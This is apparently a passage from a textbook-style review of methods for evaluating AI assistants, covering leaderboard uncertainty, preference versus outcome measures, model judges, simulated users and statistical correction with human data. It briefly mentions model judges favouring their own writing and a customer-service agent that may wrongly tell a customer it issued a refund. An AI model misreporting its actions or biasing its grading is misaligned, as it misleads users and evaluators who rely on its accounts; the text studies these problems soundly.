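A confidence interval for each model doesn't show how likely the top-ranked model is to really be the best. With many models close together, one of them will probably beat a better one by luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) studied this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy on benchmarks. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of prompts, the reported winner was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

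Their remedy is to report a set of models that might be the best. Building this set requires each model's score on every prompt. They repeatedly draw a new sample from the prompts and recalculate the differences between models to see how much these vary by chance. The set keeps every model that the data can't rule out as the best, and contains the best model at least 95% of the time. On the six tasks they examined, the sets included 8 to 35 models.

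Most of this evidence comes from accuracy scores, but the researchers found the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena. The size of the set for a real preference leaderboard would depend on the number of votes and how close the models are. Someone choosing from such a set can reasonably go by price, speed or privacy, because the ranking provides no good evidence that the top model is better than the others in the set.

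### When to use preferences

Preferences are the right measure when the user's enjoyment is the goal. If people find one chatbot's jokes funnier or its voice more pleasant, no further outcome could prove them wrong. Preferences are also useful when people can easily check what matters, such as whether a picture shows what they asked for. They are least reliable when the benefit or harm comes later, when users can't judge accuracy, or when the better response is unwelcome. In these cases, researchers should measure an outcome as well as preferences.

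| Use | Outcome to measure alongside preference |
|---|---|
| Jokes, voices, pictures for oneself | None needed |
| Writing for other people | How its readers respond, for example with a job interview |
| Health advice | Share of users who then choose the right course of action |
| Programming | Time to working code, and how much of it needs fixing later |
| Teaching | Score on a later test without the assistant |
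| Emotional support | The user's distress and relationships some weeks later |
| Explanations of a model | Decisions on cases that include the model's errors |

The last row matters because participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

A researcher can measure both outcomes and preferences by randomly assigning people to one of two systems, recording the outcome, and only then showing them responses from both systems and asking which they prefer. Suppose 60% of patients prefer chatbot A, but 50% of A's users choose the right course of action, compared with 58% of B's. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, a hospital should choose B. It can still use the preferences to improve B by finding out what patients liked about A and testing whether adding it to B preserves B's advantage.

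## Replacing participants with model judges and simulated users

Measuring outcomes and preferences takes many hours of participants' time, and a developer may have a new version to test every week. Language models can replace participants in two roles. A model judge replaces the rater by scoring a response or conversation, or by picking the better of two. A simulated user replaces the person doing the task by writing the user's messages to the assistant under test, and a study that uses both a simulated user and a model judge has no human participants.

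Model judges and simulated users need separate checks. A judge can misread a conversation with a real person, and a simulated user can produce an unrealistic conversation that every judge would score the same way.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model with instructions about whom to play. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, wrote such instructions for 806 tasks in health, coding, maths, finance, customer service and travel. In a health task, the assistant plays a doctor and the simulated user plays a patient, whose instructions have four parts:

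- The persona describes how the patient communicates. One persona knows little about medicine, worries about privacy, is short of time and volunteers little.
- The hidden goal is what this patient wants from the conversation, such as knowing why a sensitive question is necessary. The assistant learns of it only if the patient brings it up.
- The private facts are the patient's symptoms and history, about 27 per case. The simulated user may disclose them but may not invent others.
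- The stopping rule ends the conversation when this patient would naturally leave, or after 20 replies from the doctor.

The simulated user doesn't see the scoring criteria, because it could use them to steer the conversation towards a high score. In five of the six domains, all personas start from the same opening message and first reply, so later differences come from the persona or chance.

Deng and colleagues score the task and the user's needs separately. The task score for coding is whether the program passes its tests, and for health it is the share of necessary topics the doctor covered. For needs, a model judge gives 1 for each need the assistant met, 0.5 for each it partly met and 0 for each it didn't meet. The needs score is the average, so an assistant that meets one need, partly meets another and doesn't meet a third scores 50%. Needs the user never expressed don't count.

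That last rule is fair to the assistant, but it can make a high score misleading. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5% on needs in health, but only 291 of 1,000 conversations contained a need that the judge could score. The model also covered only 41% of the necessary topics. A needs score should therefore be reported with the number of conversations it is based on.

#### What PersonaChatBench found

Deng and colleagues tested 20 models. The gap in average task score between the best-served and worst-served users ranged from 1.6 points in maths to 9.0 in customer service. In health, all 20 models covered more topics with a well-informed, talkative patient than with a private, hurried one. In coding, 44% of the conversations that produced a working program left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet.

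A developer can use these results to decide which kinds of user to investigate, but no study has compared these simulated users with people. An automatic audit found that 95.7% of simulated users outside the health domain kept to their persona and facts. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish that the simulated users behave like people.

GPT-6 Luna was one of the models under test, but it also played most of the users and did most of the grading and auditing. It came 18th on tasks but fourth on meeting needs, where OpenAI's models took the first four places. Luna may be good at responding to requests, or it may have favoured its own writing, as model judges tend to do. Having people, or a judge from another company, regrade a sample would help separate these explanations.

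### Checking a substitute against people

The check needs several assistants that people have already used. First, the researcher has the model judge rate people's conversations with them and compares its ratings with the participants' own, which tests the judge alone. Next, simulated users attempt the same tasks with the same assistants. If the judge agreed with people in the first step, any new disagreement probably comes from the simulated users. Comparing a second group of participants with the first shows how closely people agree with one another, which is the most agreement one can expect from a substitute.

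The researcher then compares the ranking of the assistants, the size of the differences between them and the kinds of failure. Agreement on the ranking is not enough, as these invented scores out of 100 show:

| Assistant | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 |
| B | 54 | 76 |
| C | 58 | 92 |

C ranks first and A last in both columns, but switching from A to C gains 32 points with simulated users and only 8 with people. A company that needs a 15-point gain to justify the cost of C would wrongly buy it if it relied on the simulated results.

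To compare failures, someone has to read failed conversations of both kinds and record what went wrong. Researchers need to repeat the whole check when the judge or the simulated user runs on a new model, or when the assistants become much better than those in the original check.

### SimulatorArena

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure for maths tutoring and document writing. They paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine models and rate the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then rated the same conversations. For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups by model and by difficulty or type of document. GPT-4o's ranking of the groups correlated with the participants' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing.

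GPT-4o also played the users. With basic instructions, its messages to the tutor averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave each simulated user a profile of a real participant, including details such as message length and how often the participant asked for clarification. The best profiles cut the average tutoring message to 24 words and raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

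Some of this improvement may be circular, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulated user was supposed to reproduce. The profiles included how the person expressed frustration or confidence. If a bad tutor frustrated a participant, the simulated user would have instructions to sound frustrated with that tutor, whatever the tutor wrote. Participants held eight or nine conversations each on average, so the researchers could have taken many of the profiles from a person's other conversations.

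The correlations across 27 groups also don't show how well simulated users rank the nine models, which is what someone choosing an assistant wants to know. Across the nine models, the correlation for tutoring was 0.88 with profiles and 0.97 with the basic instructions. For writing, it was only 0.37 with profiles. However, participants gave seven of the nine writing assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so the human ranking was mostly noise, and the writing results can't show whether simulated users can rank good assistants.

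Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 models with simulated users, and GPT-5 came first. No participant had used GPT-5, so this ranking relies on a check that involved older and mostly weaker models.

### How simulated customers differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce. Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests, such as returning an order, and a program checks whether the shop's database ends up correct. A language model normally plays the customer, but both studies had people play the role using the same instructions.

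Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. GPT-4o's messages as a customer show some likely reasons:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
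| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A program counted these by matching words, so the figures are approximate. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while people let the agent ask for them. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest trying something else.

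Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, agent success and ratings into an index of how closely simulated users resemble people. The best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 93. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, telling a model how people behave made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6. The index doesn't cover fatigue, and the gap could be wider in long tasks, where people may lose patience, than in these short conversations.

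The study also tested GPT-5.1 as a judge. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than participants did, by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the task had succeeded.

The program's verdicts also differed from the participants'. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic score. But customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund. Earlier audits also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring, so neither verdict is a reliable standard by itself.

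#### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a benchmark score depends partly on the arbitrary choice of that model.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks of varying difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Simulation made hard tasks look too hard and moderate tasks look too easy. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

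Part of the first error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in a second round of simulation too. The choice of tasks can't explain the second error, since repeating the moderate tasks in simulation should have given roughly 60% again.

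The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% and 40% of them, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see too many of the agent's mistakes and too few misunderstandings. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and simulation predicted its success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

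Participants in both studies were playing a role they had been given. A real customer knows which jacket she wants to return, but a participant can misread the instructions, so the experiment itself may have caused some of the "user errors". Recordings of real customers would avoid this problem, though the researcher could no longer give everyone the same tasks.

### A companion for young caregivers

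*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots for people aged 18 to 25 who look after someone with a health problem. One was Google's Gemma 3, and the other, Carebot, was the same model after further training on 9,500 invented conversations.

Three wellbeing experts read replies without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Carebot's, which they found warmer and less generic. The paper also describes their work as a review by the research team. Two model judges each compared 54 pairs of replies in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the judge's choice stayed the same. GLM 5.2 preferred Carebot in 39 of its 46 consistent pairs (85%), but it had also written Carebot's training conversations and may have favoured its own style. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no overall preference. It chose each model 14 times, and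 its choice changed with the order in the other 26 pairs. The paper's abstract mentions only the 85% result.

The researchers then had 90 people talk to one of the two chatbots. The average rating out of 10 was 7.44 for the original model and 7.38 for Carebot (p = 0.30).

This null result is good evidence against a large improvement in ratings, but it doesn't show that people liked the two equally. The paper doesn't report how much ratings varied. If their standard deviation was 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for Carebot's advantage runs from about −0.9 to 0.8, so Carebot could be half a point better or worse. With that standard deviation and 45 people per group, the true difference would have to be about 1.2 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

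The researchers also assigned people to groups by time slot rather than at random, and about seven in ten users of the original model reported caregiving duties, compared with about half of Carebot's users. When the researchers included every response, Carebot's average was slightly higher than the original model's. The experts could still be right, because they compared replies side by side, which detects smaller differences than ratings from separate groups who each saw one chatbot.

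The users revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed. Of the 45 people in each group, 22 found Carebot too practical, compared with 6 for the original model (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). But 21 found the original model too emotional, compared with 10 for Carebot, so the training seems to have replaced one complaint with another. The researchers could have asked a judge to score how practical the replies were, but only users could tell them how much practical advice was too much.

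### Screening with substitutes

The main argument for substitutes is their lower price. In SimulatorArena, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated user. The saving comes from reuse, since Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting human conversations and about $50,000 running models for all their experiments.

Simulated users can also do things that participants can't. A simulated user can start the same problem afresh with each of 20 assistants, whereas a person would remember the answer. Researchers can also use simulated users to test how assistants respond to emergencies. One participant in the caregiver study, which recruited in India, reported that the original model had answered a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with helplines for the United States and Canada. A simulated user instructed to disclose such thoughts from India could have exposed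 this fault before anyone in distress encountered it.

The main objection is that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the assistant it tests. If both misunderstand a medical term in the same way, the conversation will go smoothly despite the error. A simulated user may also follow an explanation that would confuse a real beginner. Telling it to act confused helps only if the researcher already knows what confuses people. In the medical-advice trial, results from simulated patients were a poor predictor of which cases people would find hard.

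Substitutes are therefore better at finding faults than at proving that a system is good. If an assistant ignores a clearly stated request from a cooperative simulated user, a developer has good reason to investigate without recruiting anyone. If the assistant works well with that simulated user, this is weak evidence that real people will succeed with it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty.

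### Combining human and simulated results

A small set of human results can also correct a large set of simulated ones. Suppose a company compares a new assistant with its current one on 1,000 tasks, and simulated users score 12 points higher with the new one. It then picks 100 of the tasks at random and has people do them with each assistant. On those 100 tasks, people gain 5 points and simulated users gain 14.

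Treating the simulated users as 900 extra participants would be a mistake. Their average gain on the other 900 tasks was about 11.8 points, so the overall average would be (100 × 5 + 900 × 11.8)/1,000 = 11.1 points, with a narrow confidence interval around a number that mostly describes language models. A better estimate is

gain = human gain on the 100 tasks + w × (simulated gain on all tasks − simulated gain on the 100 tasks).

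With w = 1, this gives 5 + (12 − 14) = 3 points. The estimate starts from the human results, and the simulated ones only correct for which tasks the company happened to pick. Here, the 100 tasks seem to have favoured the new assistant slightly. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and it is the basis of prediction-powered inference in machine learning.

How much it helps depends on how well simulated gains predict human gains from task to task. If both vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margins of error are:

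| Method | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human results only | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |
| Combined, w = 1 | ±2.7 | ±4.3 |
| Combined, best w | ±2.6 | ±3.6 |

When the correlation between simulated and human results is weak, full correction is worse than ignoring the simulation. If simulated and human gains have the same variance, the best weight w equals their correlation, so a poor simulation gets little weight. In SimulatorArena, simulated and human ratings of individual tutoring conversations had a correlation of about 0.4. At that correlation, 900 extra simulated tasks add about as much precision as human results on 17 more tasks.

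The method assumes that the company chose the 100 tasks at random. If people did only the easy ones, the correction would be wrong for the hard ones, and the opposite errors that Seshadri and colleagues found suggest it could be badly wrong. The method also assumes that the participants resemble the real users, because the correction can only make the simulation match the people who took part. The company must not have used the same human results to improve the simulated users, since the simulation would then look more accurate than it is. If each participant does several tasks, the margins of error need to be wider.

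A cheaper method uses no new participants and predicts the gain with people from the simulated gain. In the invented comparison of assistants A, B and C, every gain with people was a quarter of the simulated gain, so a simulated gain of 12 points for a new assistant would predict a gain of 3 points with people. This assumes that the ratio stays the same for the new assistant, and three older assistants are very little evidence for that.
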